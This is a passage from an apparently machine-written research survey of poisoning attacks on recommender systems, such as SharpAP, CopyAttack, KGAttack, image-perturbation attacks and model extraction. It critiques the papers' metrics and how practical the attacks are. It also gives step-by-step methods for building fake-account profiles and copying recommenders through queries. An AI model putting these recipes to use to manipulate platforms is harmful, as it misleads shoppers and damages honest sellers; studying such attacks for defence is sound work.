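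So an attack can work better on a model it was not designed for. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with another surrogate and suggested that a structure shared with Mult-VAE might explain it. A seller who doesn't know which model the platform uses can't tell in advance whether they will get the 7% or the 76%.

In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (April 2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues found a more consistent loss of effect on models other than the surrogate. They ran RevAdv on MovieLens 1M, again with WRMF as the surrogate, and promoted five films with fake profiles equal to 1% of users. HR@10 rose by 32% on WRMF but by only 16–22% on three other models. They concluded that the fake profiles fitted the surrogate too closely.

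Their remedy, SharpAP, designs the profiles for a surrogate that has been made slightly less favourable to the attacker. After each round of training, SharpAP shifts the surrogate's parameters a short distance in the direction that most reduces the target's exposure. It then improves the fake profiles against this altered model before training again. In the notation of the two-level formula from the previous section, with f now standing for the surrogate, the attacker's problem becomes

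M* = argmax over M of [ min over δ of E(f, Θ*(M) + δ, U) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the shift in the parameters and ε is the largest shift allowed. If ε is very small, the attack is the same as before. If it is too large, the altered surrogate no longer resembles a working recommender and the attack gets weaker. The extra step added only 18 seconds to a RevAdv run of 465 seconds.

The next table shows how often at least one of the five target films appeared in a user's top 20 on MovieLens 1M. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank chosen items above the rest. LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL treat the data as a network that links users to items.

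| Victim model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

SharpAP raised RevAdv's hit ratio by about 30% on BPR and LightGCN, by 15–17% on SGL and SimGCL, and by 5% on the surrogate. Xie and colleagues also report gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, but those compare SharpAP with no attack. On BPR, RevAdv alone gained 0.39 percentage points, close to the reported variation between runs of about 0.3 points, while RevAdv with SharpAP gained 1.4 points. SharpAP also improved four other attacks on all five models, so its improvement of RevAdv is unlikely to be due to chance.

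The loss in transfer that the researchers describe was not universal. In the top 20, RevAdv without SharpAP had a larger relative effect on SimGCL (34%) than on its own surrogate (21%). When the researchers repeated the experiment with LightGCN as the surrogate, the SharpAP results for WRMF and BPR matched those in the table above to four decimal places. Two different surrogates are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set may be a copying error.

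Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse SharpAP can do on the victim than on the surrogate, assuming that the victim's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's. That assumption is doubtful even for two training runs of the same model. In matrix factorisation, applying the same rotation to every user and item embedding leaves all the dot products unchanged, so two runs can give identical recommendations from very different parameters. The evidence for SharpAP therefore comes more from the experiments than from the proof, and in all of those experiments the attacker had the complete interaction data.

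### What offline experiments leave out

Percentages can hide how few people an attack reaches. The table converts some of the hit ratios above, and one from a larger dataset of Amazon books, into numbers of real users.

| Attack and victim model | Dataset | Real users | Fake accounts | Extra users reached | What counts as reaching a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison model on NeuMF | MovieLens 100K | 943 | 47 | 12 | The target in the top 10 |
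| Poison model on NeuMF | MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 302 | 50 | The target in the top 10 |
| RevAdv on NeuMF | Gowalla | 13,100 | 131 | 100 | Any of five popular targets in the top 50 |
| RevAdv on Mult-VAE | Gowalla | 13,100 | 131 | 950 | Any of five popular targets in the top 50 |
| RevAdv with SharpAP on LightGCN | MovieLens 1M | 6,014 | 60 | 135 | Any of five targets in the top 20 |
| RevAdv with SharpAP on LightGCN | Amazon books | 52,643 | 526 | 16 | Any of five targets in the top 20 |

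In four of these six cases, the attacker created more accounts than they gained viewers. On the Amazon dataset, the largest with 91,599 books, 526 accounts with about 30,000 recorded actions reached 16 more people. Even the best combination of attack and victim on that dataset reached fewer than 50. Xie and colleagues attribute a similar, smaller difference between MovieLens and Gowalla to Gowalla having more items competing for the same places. A commercial catalogue can be far larger than any of these. But a seller might be content to reach a small group of likely buyers, which an average over all users does not measure.

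The datasets also leave out many of the items that sellers most want to promote, such as newly listed products. Researchers usually delete users and items with few interactions because recommenders handle them poorly. Tang and colleagues removed every venue with fewer than 15 check-ins, and Huang and colleagues cut their music dataset from 17,632 artists to 1,594.

Researchers disagree about whether unpopular items are harder to promote. Tang and colleagues concluded that they are. Their attack on WRMF added 3.9 percentage points to the hit ratio of the most popular venues and 1.8 points to that of the least popular half. In relative terms, however, the less popular venues gained more, rising 37-fold from 0.05%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on MovieLens 100K, unpopular films ended with a higher hit ratio than randomly chosen ones, 2.06% against 1.51%.

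The experiments also simplify timing. The researchers add all the fake profiles at once and then train the victim on the complete data, so training includes every fake action. A real platform chooses when to retrain and which records to include, and its customers keep buying things between updates. If people click on a promoted item, those clicks could keep it in the recommendation lists after the fake accounts stop, and if they ignore it, the effect could fade. A fixed dataset contains no reactions to the attack, so it cannot show which would happen.

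Most of these experiments also had no step for removing fake accounts. Huang and colleagues ran one test with screening, on MovieLens 100K. They trained a classifier on 300 real users and 300 fake ones generated by the attack being tested, then removed every account it flagged before training the recommender. With fake profiles at 5% of users, the classifier missed 23% of those made with the poison model and wrongly removed 13% of real users, an error rate few platforms would accept. Screening reduced the attack's HR@10 from 1.51% to 0.67%. With fake profiles at 1% of users, the random, bandwagon, gradient and poison-model attacks all had an HR@10 of 0.29% after screening, compared with 0.25% for no attack, so knowing the model and data no longer gave the attacker any advantage.

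## Offline experiments that learn from repeated feedback

The attackers in the previous section designed all their fake profiles before injecting any. An attacker without gradients can instead learn by trial and error, by injecting a few profiles, reading the recommendation lists shown to accounts they control, and adjusting the next profiles. Researchers automate this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In these attacks, an action is the choice of an item or a profile, and the reward is usually the hit ratio among the attacker's own accounts.

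### Trial and error in the toy shop

Suppose the toy shop uses the scoring rule modelled on Amazon's, but the tray's seller doesn't know this. The seller buys a kettle and a teapot with one account, which serves as an observer, and then adds fake profiles that each contain a kettle, a teapot and a tray. The reward is 1 if the tray comes first on the observer's list and 0 otherwise.

| Fake profiles added | Mug's score | Tray's score | Reward |
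|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3, after an earlier profile with only a lamp and a tray | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0 |

The seller sees the rewards but not the scores. After two profiles, the tray's score is almost as high as the mug's, but the reward is the same as for doing nothing. A seller who stopped there would abandon a basket that works with one more account. A learner therefore needs many trials to tell a nearly successful profile from a useless one.

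In the last row, the seller had already tried a profile with a lamp and a tray. That profile makes the tray more popular overall without linking it to tea, which lowers the tray's score under this rule. As a result, the seller now gains nothing from the same three good profiles. To compare two sets of profiles fairly, the seller would have to remove the first set before trying the second.

In *PoisonRec*, Song and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning for an attacker with very little knowledge of the recommender. Their program injects fake behaviour, observes the reward and improves its strategy. A catalogue has too many items to try each one, so they arranged the items in a binary tree, and the program chooses an item through a series of left-or-right decisions. For a catalogue of 3,532 films, 12 decisions are enough. They tested the attack on eight recommenders and four datasets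 and reported good results on various recommenders.

### Copying profiles from another service

CopyAttack, which Fan and colleagues published in the same year, copies real people's histories from a second service. The researchers used real histories because detection methods had become good at spotting generated ones. They chose reinforcement learning because it needs only the victim model's recommendation lists.

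1. Sort the second service's users into a tree, with people of similar taste on neighbouring branches.
2. Block every branch on which nobody has watched the target film.
3. Start at the top of the tree and let a small neural network choose a branch at each fork, until the path ends at one user.
4. Let another network decide how much of that user's history to keep, from 10% to 100%, centred on the target. Keeping half of a ten-film history with the target in fifth place leaves the third to seventh films.
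5. Inject the trimmed profile. After every third injection, read the lists of 50 observing accounts and use the target's hit ratio as the reward.
6. Adjust the networks and return to step 3, until the attacker has used 30 profiles.

The tree reduces the number of options at each decision. With 93,702 users from the film site Flixster, the program makes three choices, each among at most 46 branches. Trimming reduces the number of recorded actions and removes films that have little to do with the target. Fan and colleagues kept an unbroken stretch of each history because selecting films at random would lose the connection between those watched around the same time, and selecting only the most similar films would look less realistic.

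When the researchers left out the trimming, HR@20 on the smaller dataset fell from 26.0% to 8.6%. When they also unblocked the branches without the target film, it fell to 3.8%, the same as with no attack, because a genuine history doesn't help the attacker unless it contains the target.

### Narrowing the choice with public facts

*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the CopyAttack paper, argues that attackers rarely have the data from a second service that CopyAttack needs. It also suggests that PoisonRec's search of the whole catalogue might produce poor profiles. Its own attack, KGAttack, uses a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that links items to their attributes, such as a film to its director. Much of this information is public.

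1. Start a fake profile with the target item.
2. Choose an "anchor" from the items already in the profile.
3. Collect items within two links of the anchor in the knowledge graph. Two films by the same director are two links apart. The pool holds 200 films, or 50 books or musicians.
4. Choose one item from the pool and add it to the profile.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the profile has 16 items, or 4 for musicians.
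6. Inject three profiles, read the lists of 50 observing accounts and adjust the networks that make the choices. Continue until the attacker has used 75 profiles.

Chen and colleagues let the program move to anchors other than the target, although always using the target would be simpler. They did this because some items have few informative attributes, and a program anchored only on such an item could keep choosing the same mediocre companions. Other anchors give it a chance to find better ones.

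KGAttack's 75 film profiles contain 1,200 recorded actions, compared with about 20,900 in CopyAttack's 30. But KGAttack receives only one reward for each batch of three profiles, so it cannot identify which profiles, or which of the 16 items in each, helped.

### What the feedback adds

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with PoisonRec and with profiles built without feedback. The table gives HR@20 on PinSage, the recommender that CopyAttack also targeted.

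| Attack | Uses feedback | MovieLens 1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| Target with random companions | No | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
| Target with random companions from the knowledge graph | No | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| PoisonRec | Yes | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| KGAttack | Yes | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |

Feedback helped much more on some datasets than on others. On Last.FM, a music dataset, KGAttack beat the better of the two simple attacks by 17 percentage points, and most of the total gain came from feedback. On Book-Crossing, an attacker who picked related books at random reached 86.2%, and feedback added 7 points. On MovieLens, feedback added 21 points to an attack that had gained 46 without it.

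The knowledge graph mattered less than KGAttack's name suggests. KGAttack beat PoisonRec by 6.2 points on MovieLens, but by only 0.4 on Book-Crossing and 1.0 on Last.FM. Chen and colleagues tested 500 ordinary users, so the last two leads amount to about two and five users per target. They reported no margins of error, and chance could explain differences that small. On Book-Crossing, the simpler design that always uses the target as the anchor scored 94.0%, slightly better than the full method.

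The same team also attacked two recommenders that they retrained on data that included the fake profiles. Attributes helped most against KGCN, which uses the knowledge graph to make recommendations. An outsider might guess that a film site takes directors and genres into account, but would not know how much weight it gives them.

CopyAttack also gained from feedback. It reached an HR@20 of 26.0% on the smaller dataset and 27.0% on the larger one, compared with 17.7% and 10.2% for the best competitor without feedback, which trimmed randomly chosen histories containing the target item.

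### Ranking the target among 100 items

These percentages are much higher than those in the previous section, where even the best attack on MovieLens 1M put a random target film into the top 10 of only 1% of users. The main reason seems to be that the target was ranked against a small sample of items instead of the full catalogue. Fan and colleagues explain that ranking every item for every user would take too long, so they ranked the test item among 100 items drawn from those the user had not interacted with. They describe this as a way to measure the recommender's quality, but they probably used it for the attack results too. Chen and colleagues write that they followed the same procedure, and they explicitly use it to decide whether a target has reached a user's list.

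An item ranked at random among 101 has a 19.8% chance (20/101) of reaching the top 20. The unattacked targets on Book-Crossing and Last.FM scored almost exactly that. In a complete ranking of Book-Crossing's 306,776 books, the average book would be in the top 20 for 0.007% of users.

The next table sets CopyAttack's results against chance. The targets were obscure films with fewer than ten interactions.

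| | HR@5 | HR@10 | HR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position among 101 items | 5.0% | 9.9% | 19.8% |
| MovieLens 10M, no attack | 2.2% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| MovieLens 10M, CopyAttack | 4.2% | 11.0% | 26.0% |
| MovieLens 20M, no attack | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| MovieLens 20M, CopyAttack | 8.0% | 12.4% | 27.0% |

On the smaller dataset, CopyAttack raised HR@20 nearly sevenfold, but it only moved unusually low-ranked films to roughly an average position, which is far too low for anyone to see. The victim's catalogue had 6,984 films, but the test compared each target film with a sample of only 100. A film ranked 1,000th in the full catalogue would still count as a hit about 93% of the time, because on average only 14 of the sampled films would rank above it.

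The published NDCG figures allow a rough estimate of how often the target came near the top of the full ranking. A film in the true top 20 would usually come first among the 101 films, and NDCG gives a full point for first place and at most 0.63 for any other. On the smaller dataset, HR@5 was 0.0220 and NDCG@5 was 0.0192 before the attack, so the target must have come first for at least 1.4% of users. After the attack, the figures were 0.0415 and 0.0205, so it came first for at most 0.7%. CopyAttack may therefore have reduced the number of people who would see the target on a real list of 20. On the larger dataset, the target came first for nobody before the attack and for at most 2.6% of users afterwards, so the attack probably helped there.

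Chen and colleagues also used sampling to compute the training reward, which makes learning easier. With 50 observing accounts, chance alone gives about ten hits per check, and the program can learn from small changes in that number. On a real site, an observer sees the top of the whole catalogue. For an average book in the Book-Crossing catalogue, only about one check in 300 would find a hit on any of the 50 lists. Even if an attack had reached 1% of users, the 50 accounts would show no hit about 60% of the time, so the program would treat a successful attack as a failure.

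### Counting the lists

In one run, CopyAttack checks its 50 observers ten times, so it reads 500 recommendation lists. KGAttack checks 25 times and reads 1,250 lists. Neither number is large, since each observer checks its recommendations only 10 or 25 times. The total number of lists read depends on how many runs the program needs to learn to choose well.

Fan and colleagues do not report how many runs CopyAttack used. They attribute its steady improvement with larger budgets to the extra rewards it collects along the way, which suggests that some learning happens within a run. However, the running times suggest that there were many runs. One run for each of the 50 target films involves 1,500 choices of profile. A version of the attack without the tree did not finish on the Netflix data in 48 hours. With only one run per film, it would have averaged more than 115 seconds per choice, far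 longer than a small network should need.

Chen and colleagues' pseudocode for KGAttack shows a single run in which the program learns as it injects profiles. Its networks start with random parameters and learn from 25 rewards, and the poor early profiles stay in the data. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of attacks and defences, lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as weaknesses of reinforcement learning in this field, so 25 rewards may be too few outside a favourable test.

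If CopyAttack needed 100 runs, it would read 50,000 lists to promote one film. Without a way to undo each run, it would also leave 3,000 fake profiles on the platform with about 2.1 million recorded actions, compared with 437,746 from real users.

### Why a live platform is harder to learn from

Researchers can undo a run by loading a saved copy of the recommender. A seller can close the fake accounts, but the trained model may keep their influence until the platform retrains it without them, and real customers may already have bought the promoted item. Whatever remains from one attempt can change the reward for the next, as with the toy shop's lamp-and-tray profile.

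In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), some of them researchers at Alibaba, raised several other objections to learning directly from a deployed recommender. An attacker cannot make the platform retrain its model and does not know when it will. Retraining took from a few hours to days, and platforms limited how often users could get feedback. If a platform retrained once a day and the attacker waited for each update, one CopyAttack run would take ten days and 100 runs would take 2.7 years.

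The PinSage experiments avoided this delay because new profiles changed the embeddings immediately, without retraining. An attacker on a platform that updates embeddings this quickly would not have to wait for retraining, but would still face the other difficulties.

One of these is noise. In the experiments, only the attacker's profiles change between two checks, whereas on a live platform customers keep buying, sellers list new items and engineers adjust the model. With 50 observers, the reward changes by two percentage points whenever the target enters or leaves one account's recommendations, whatever the cause.

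Account screening adds another source of error. If the platform removes some fake profiles between checks, the reward falls, and the program learns to avoid the items in the latest profiles even if those items didn't cause the drop. The platform may also remove observers, and replacing them changes the group used to measure the attack's success.

Zhang and colleagues responded by training their program against a local simulator, which requires the attacker to have the complete activity history of all users. *Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (2023), the sequel to CopyAttack, similarly adds a surrogate model trained on the second service's data.

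### Learning by changing an image

Feedback is easier to use when the attacker changes an item's content, because the change can take effect at ranking time. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) studied sellers who upload their own product photos. The recommenders they attacked use a public image classifier to turn each photo into 2,048 numbers, called features, which then pass through private layers that contribute to the item's score.

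The attacker wants to know how each pixel affects the score. Cohen and colleagues split this into two parts:

∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

Here s is the item's score for a user, f is the list of features and p is the image. The attacker can calculate the second factor, the effect of pixels on features, because the classifier is public. They have to estimate the first, the effect of features on the score, from feedback.

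1. Make several slightly altered versions of the photo and compute the features of each.
2. Upload the versions one at a time and note the item's position on an observing account's list.
3. Convert each position r in a catalogue of N items into an approximate score, 1 − r/N.
4. Find the change in features that best explains the differences in score.
5. Use the public classifier to work out which pixel changes would produce it, and alter the photo slightly in that direction.
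6. Repeat, for at most 20 steps, because the distortion became noticeable beyond that.

An exact solution needs 2,048 versions per step. Cohen and colleagues found that using far fewer worked better, because the exact solution overfitted to one set of versions and did not raise the hit ratio at all. With 16 versions per step, the attack put the item into the top 20 about half the time after 15 steps and 240 uploads. With 64 versions per step, it needed only 8 steps but 512 uploads.

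The seller does not have to wait for retraining or undo earlier attempts, because each new photo replaces the previous photo's effect on the ranking. But the platform has to process every upload. If a new photo took an hour to affect the ranking, the 640 uploads in the main experiment would take almost four weeks.

In that experiment, the attacker knew one person's purchase history and gave the observing account the same history. The table shows HR@20 for 100 random pairs of a user and a target item on two recommenders, VBPR and DeepStyle. DeepStyle also uses product categories.

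| What the attacker can see | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 91% | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| The item's exact score | 58% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| The item's position in the full ranking | 53% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| The item's position, but only within the top 1% | 23% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

These results mean more than CopyAttack's because the target item competed with the whole catalogue of 455,412 clothing items or 224,852 electronics items. A random item would reach the top 20 for less than 0.01% of users. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker saw positions instead of scores. It also worked on electronics, where photos improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2%, so a feature that adds little accuracy can still give a seller considerable influence.

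The last row is closest to the conditions in a real shop, but the top 1% of the clothing catalogue is still more than 4,500 items, far more than most shopping sites would show in one list. The VBPR result on electronics is also strange, because the attacker did much better with less information, and Cohen and colleagues do not explain why.

Most sellers want to reach many people whose histories they do not know. In the experiment for this case, the attacker had 200 observing accounts, each with one random item in its history. Before each step, the attacker read all 200 rankings, then improved the photo for an account where the item already ranked fairly high. Each step also tested 64 versions of the photo, so 20 steps required 5,280 rankings. When the attacker could see only the top 1% of each ranking, the target reached about 1.6% of users, a much smaller share than in the table but still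 a large audience on a big platform.

Copying the photo of the most popular item in the same category did not work. It moved targets up the ranking by thousands of places on average, but the hit ratio stayed close to zero. TextSimu, the text-rewriting attack, also uses rounds of feedback.

### Repeated feedback in 2025 and 2026

Some recent attacks still learn from the victim model. *DRLAttack* (2025) describes a program that generates fake profiles, adds them to the training data, checks the resulting recommendation lists and repeats this until its strategy stabilizes. The program copies its learned parameters to a second network every 100 episodes, so training presumably takes at least several hundred episodes. With 30 observing accounts and one injection per episode, 100 episodes would require checking 3,000 lists and 100 rounds of retraining.

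To make rewards more informative, the attack counts the target's position in the list as well as its presence. With a list of ten, an observer earns 11 points if the target is first and 2 if it is tenth. However, a target just outside the list still earns nothing.

In the black-box test, the attack reached an HR@10 of 16% with fake profiles equal to 1% of users, while simple attacks reached at most 7% with ten times as many. The result is hard to compare with others because the researchers measured it on 100 accounts with invented histories. On real users, a white-box version reached an HR@10 of between 0.9% and 3.0% for popular and niche targets. Knowing less about the system should not make an attack several times more effective, so the invented accounts may explain much of the difference, although the black-box version also had an improved network. The black-box attacker also had more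 information than the term suggests, since the attack used the training data to find companion items and to model its observers on real users.

In the same experiments, the hit ratio rose with the number of observers when accounts were not screened. With a detector that looks for accounts whose ratings differ from the average, the hit ratio of an attack with 30 fake profiles fell sharply once the number of observers reached 70. The researchers suggest that the program's fake profiles had become more generic and easier to detect.

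In September 2026, *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* introduced AGAS, which builds its fake profiles over several rounds and reads the lists recommended to them, so an attacker may not need separate observer accounts. However, if a site leaves out items people already own, a fake account stops being a useful observer once it has bought the target item.

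Other recent attacks also learn by trial and error, but on the attacker's own computer. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, from June 2026, describes an attack that aims to make recommendations less accurate for one gender than for the other. On MovieLens 1M, each pass starts from a clean state and chooses 160 films for each of 180 profiles, or 28,800 choices in total. The attacker can repeat these passes because the rewards come from a surrogate model that the attacker can retrain at will. In a February 2026 attack, Zhang and colleagues use a limited number of queries to train such a surrogate, then design the fake profiles from its gradients.

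## Offline experiments with few queries and few fake accounts

An attack that learns on the platform itself quickly uses up queries and fake profiles. Researchers have tried two ways to use fewer. One is to use a fixed number of queries to train a surrogate model, then design the attack on that model, where trials require no further queries or fake profiles. The other is to design fake profiles that each have a larger effect, so that a few may be enough.

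### Copying a recommender from its recommendations

Training a surrogate on another model's outputs is called model extraction. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) applied it to sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Their attacker has no real interaction data but knows the catalogue, can submit any invented history and can read the top 100 recommendations.

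1. Start an invented history with a random item.
2. Submit the history and save the 100 recommended items in order.
3. Pick one of the 100 at random and add it to the history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the history has 200 films, or 50 items for computer games and beauty products.
5. Create 5,000 histories this way, then train the surrogate to reproduce the saved lists.

Picking from the recommendations makes the histories resemble those of real users, because the victim model learned to predict what real users choose next.

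The lists contain no scores, so the surrogate has to learn from the order alone. For each list, training on MovieLens 1M minimises

L = mean of max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + 0.75) + mean of max(0, s_random − sᵢ + 1.5)

Here sᵢ is the surrogate's score for the item in position i, and s_random is its score for a random item from the whole catalogue. If the victim ranks a kettle just above a teapot and the surrogate scores them 2.0 and 1.6, the first term adds 1.6 − 2.0 + 0.75 = 0.35. The penalty disappears once the kettle's score is 0.75 higher than the teapot's. The second term similarly pushes the scores of listed items above those of random ones.

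Yue and colleagues measured agreement, the share of the victim's top ten that also appears in the surrogate's top ten. With NARM, a recurrent neural network, as both victim and surrogate, agreement on MovieLens 1M was 74.7%. A surrogate trained on random histories reached only 60.5%, although it predicted real users' next choices almost as well as the victim did. Two models can be equally accurate and still recommend different items, so accuracy is a poor test of how closely a surrogate matches its victim.

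An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to guess which one to use for the surrogate model. Across three architectures and three datasets, NARM was the best surrogate, with an average agreement of 59.7%, compared with 47.1% for BERT4Rec, a transformer.

### How many queries 5,000 histories take

Yue and colleagues counted each finished history as one query, which gives a budget of 5,000. But the attacker reads a new recommendation list after every added item. If each list counts as a query, the budget is about a million on MovieLens 1M and 250,000 on each of the other two datasets. Both exceed the 100,000 queries that Grosse and colleagues gave as the upper limit for most model-copying methods.

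The attacker needs an even larger interaction budget if it has to record every item with a real account. On MovieLens 1M, 5,000 accounts with 200 films each would equal 83% of the number of real users and produce about as many interactions as the whole dataset. The poisoning attack that follows uses only 60 accounts, so nearly all of the accounts would be used for learning.

### From a better copy to a better attack

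Yue and colleagues used the surrogate for two kinds of attack. The first, profile pollution, adds items to a real person's history to change their recommendations. It needs no retraining, but the attacker must control the person's account or device, for example through malware, so an ordinary seller couldn't carry it out. On the Steam games dataset, two added items raised the target's average NDCG@10 from 0.070 to 0.381.

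The second attack adds fake profiles equal in number to 1% of users and retrains the victim. Each profile alternates the target with items that the surrogate considers unlikely to accompany it, so that the victim learns to recommend the target after almost any item. Average NDCG@10 rose from 0.066 to 0.240 on Amazon Beauty, but only from about 0.06 to 0.09 on MovieLens 1M and from 0.07 to 0.08 on Steam. All these figures come from ranking each target against 100 sampled items, so they overstate how often it would reach a real recommendation list.

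The poisoning attack worked best on Beauty, where the surrogates were the least faithful, with an average agreement of 36% compared with 67% on MovieLens and 70% on Steam. Yue and colleagues also designed the fake profiles on the victim itself, as if the surrogate were perfect, and got similar results. They suggest that the method of generating profiles limits the attack more than the surrogate's quality does. Fidelity mattered more for profile pollution. With NARM, attacks designed on the surrogate were 95% as effective as those designed on the victim on MovieLens, but only 56% as effective on Beauty.

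Most later work has nevertheless concentrated on better copies. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) kept the budget of 5,000 histories and gave the attacker up to 10% of the real data. The attacker uses this data to learn which recommended items people choose and when they choose something outside the list, then generates more realistic histories. The surrogate doesn't train on the real data directly. A further training term corrects items that the surrogate ranks too high or too low, but it made little difference, raising agreement from 74.9% to 75.2% in one test.

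The February 2026 framework by Zhang and colleagues changes how the surrogate learns from each list. It gives higher positions more weight and trains the surrogate to match these weights as well as the order. With the published settings, first place has 1.6 times the weight of tenth place and 6.7 times that of hundredth. Zhang and colleagues justify the declining weights by the way people's attention fades as they read down a list. However, a much steeper decline produced a less faithful copy than the 2021 method, so this explanation remains doubtful.

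The table shows top-ten agreement when victim and surrogate were both NARM.

| Method | Real data used for extraction | MovieLens 1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random histories (2021) | None | 60.5% | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Histories built from recommendations (2021) | None | 74.7% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| Few-shot extraction (2024) | 10% | 75.2% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Declining weights (2026) | None | 75.7% | 76.3% | 46.8% |

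The first three methods used 5,000 histories. The 2026 paper describes its budget only as limited, so its gains may partly come from a different number of queries.

Real data helped most on Beauty, where users have only nine interactions on average and the catalogue has 54,542 items. Even 1% of the data gave an agreement of 61.8%. On MovieLens, 10% of the data added less than a percentage point to what an attacker could achieve without any. Zhang and Liu don't examine how the attacker would get the data, though they mention social engineering and unauthorised database access as possibilities. They also report no attack on the victim, so their experiments don't show whether the closer copy would help a seller.

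The 2026 framework includes attack results for profile pollution, in which the attacker edits real people's histories. With BERT4Rec on MovieLens, the new extraction method raised the copy's agreement with the original model from 58.1% to 63.1%, and the attack's success rate from 81.7% to 83.7%. Choosing companion items that often occur with the target item added only 0.2 points by itself. This suggests that a better copy helps a little in profile pollution. For fake profiles, the 2021 comparison with a perfect copy gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

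### Reading item similarities from public lists

Many shops show related products on every item's page, under headings like "Customers who viewed this item also viewed". An attacker can read these lists without an account or a fake history. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used these lists to work out which items a recommender treats as similar.

1. Open an item's page, save the list of related items, choose one of them, and repeat.
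2. Train embeddings in which listed items lie closer to the page's item than unlisted ones do, with higher-ranked items closest.
3. Calculate how the embeddings would have to change for the target to become a close neighbour of many other items.
4. Convert that change into extra co-occurrences, the number of times each pair of items should appear together.
5. Fill the fake profiles with those pairs.

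In the experiments, each profile had 50 interactions, made up of ten pairs and 30 popular items. The method works out which purchases should produce the desired similarities, so the attacker never has to retrain a copy of the victim recommender.

The researchers tested the first two steps on real websites but did not attack those sites. The embeddings reproduced 73.8% of Amazon's top-ten lists of related items across the whole site, 80.1% of its lists for books, and 97.4% of Airbnb's lists for Manhattan. The test items came from the training data, so these figures partly measure how well the model reproduced lists it was trained on. At the researchers' limit of four requests per minute, reading 50,000 Amazon pages would take almost nine days.

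The next table compares the full attack with other attacks on ALS, a form of matrix factorisation, in offline tests using MovieLens 100K. The percentages are the share of top-ten places that a group of target films occupied, so they cannot be compared with hit ratios elsewhere.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | 1% fake users (9 accounts) | 5% fake users (47 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average ratings | 0.94% | 3.85% |
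| Bandwagon | Popular films | 1.52% | 12.42% |
| Reverse Attack | Recommendation lists | 2.62% | 25.42% |
| Gradient attack by Li and colleagues | The model and all its data | 4.82% | 30.58% |

With nine accounts, Reverse Attack was about half as effective as the white-box attack. With 47, it reached 83% of the white-box result. It also worked on eight other recommenders, including neural networks and one that uses a knowledge graph.

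The attacker needed far more lists than one would expect from these account numbers. For each dataset, the researchers collected 100,000 lists, as many as MovieLens 100K has ratings. They also used a different collection method from the one above, in which fake users rate random items and the attacker reads their recommendations. If each list required a new account, the attacker would need about 100 times as many observers as the dataset has real users. The attack therefore needs less real interaction data, and fewer accounts on sites with public item pages, but it still needs many queries.

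The attack is more practical in a small part of a catalogue. In a test on blues albums, a category with 6,772 users, 100 fake accounts gave the target albums 42.9% of the top-ten places. Of the Amazon subcategories checked, 27% had fewer than 1,000 items. A seller competing in one of these could read every item page in a few hours at four requests per minute.

### Learning from a system's explanations

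Some recommenders show users why they are seeing an item. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest part of a user's history whose removal would have taken the item off the list. For example, a shop might state that it would not have recommended a mug if the shopper had not bought a kettle. This explanation shows that the kettle made the difference, whereas an ordinary list shows only that the mug ranked highly for someone with a kettle and a teapot.

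*The Dark Side of Explanations* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2023) uses this extra information in an attack called H-CARS. The attacker trains a surrogate that represents recommendations as logical rules, such as "kettle and teapot imply mug". An explanation adds a contrasting example in which the kettle is absent and the rule should fail. The attacker then finds the change in the target item's embedding that would make the rules recommend the item to more people, and creates fake users whose interactions push the embedding that way.

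The table shows how often any of five target items reached a top-ten list when fake accounts made up 5% of users. The victim model was NCF, a neural network related to matrix factorisation. RAPU-R is the strongest competing attack in three of the four columns, with no ties.

 In the last column, the victim is instead RCF, which also uses relations between items.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K, 80% of data known | MovieLens 100K, 30% known | Yelp, 30% known | MovieLens 100K, 30% known, RCF |
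|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.26% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| DL-Attack | 0.82% | 0.23% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| RAPU-R | 0.86% | 0.29% | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| H-CARS | 0.91% | 0.35% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

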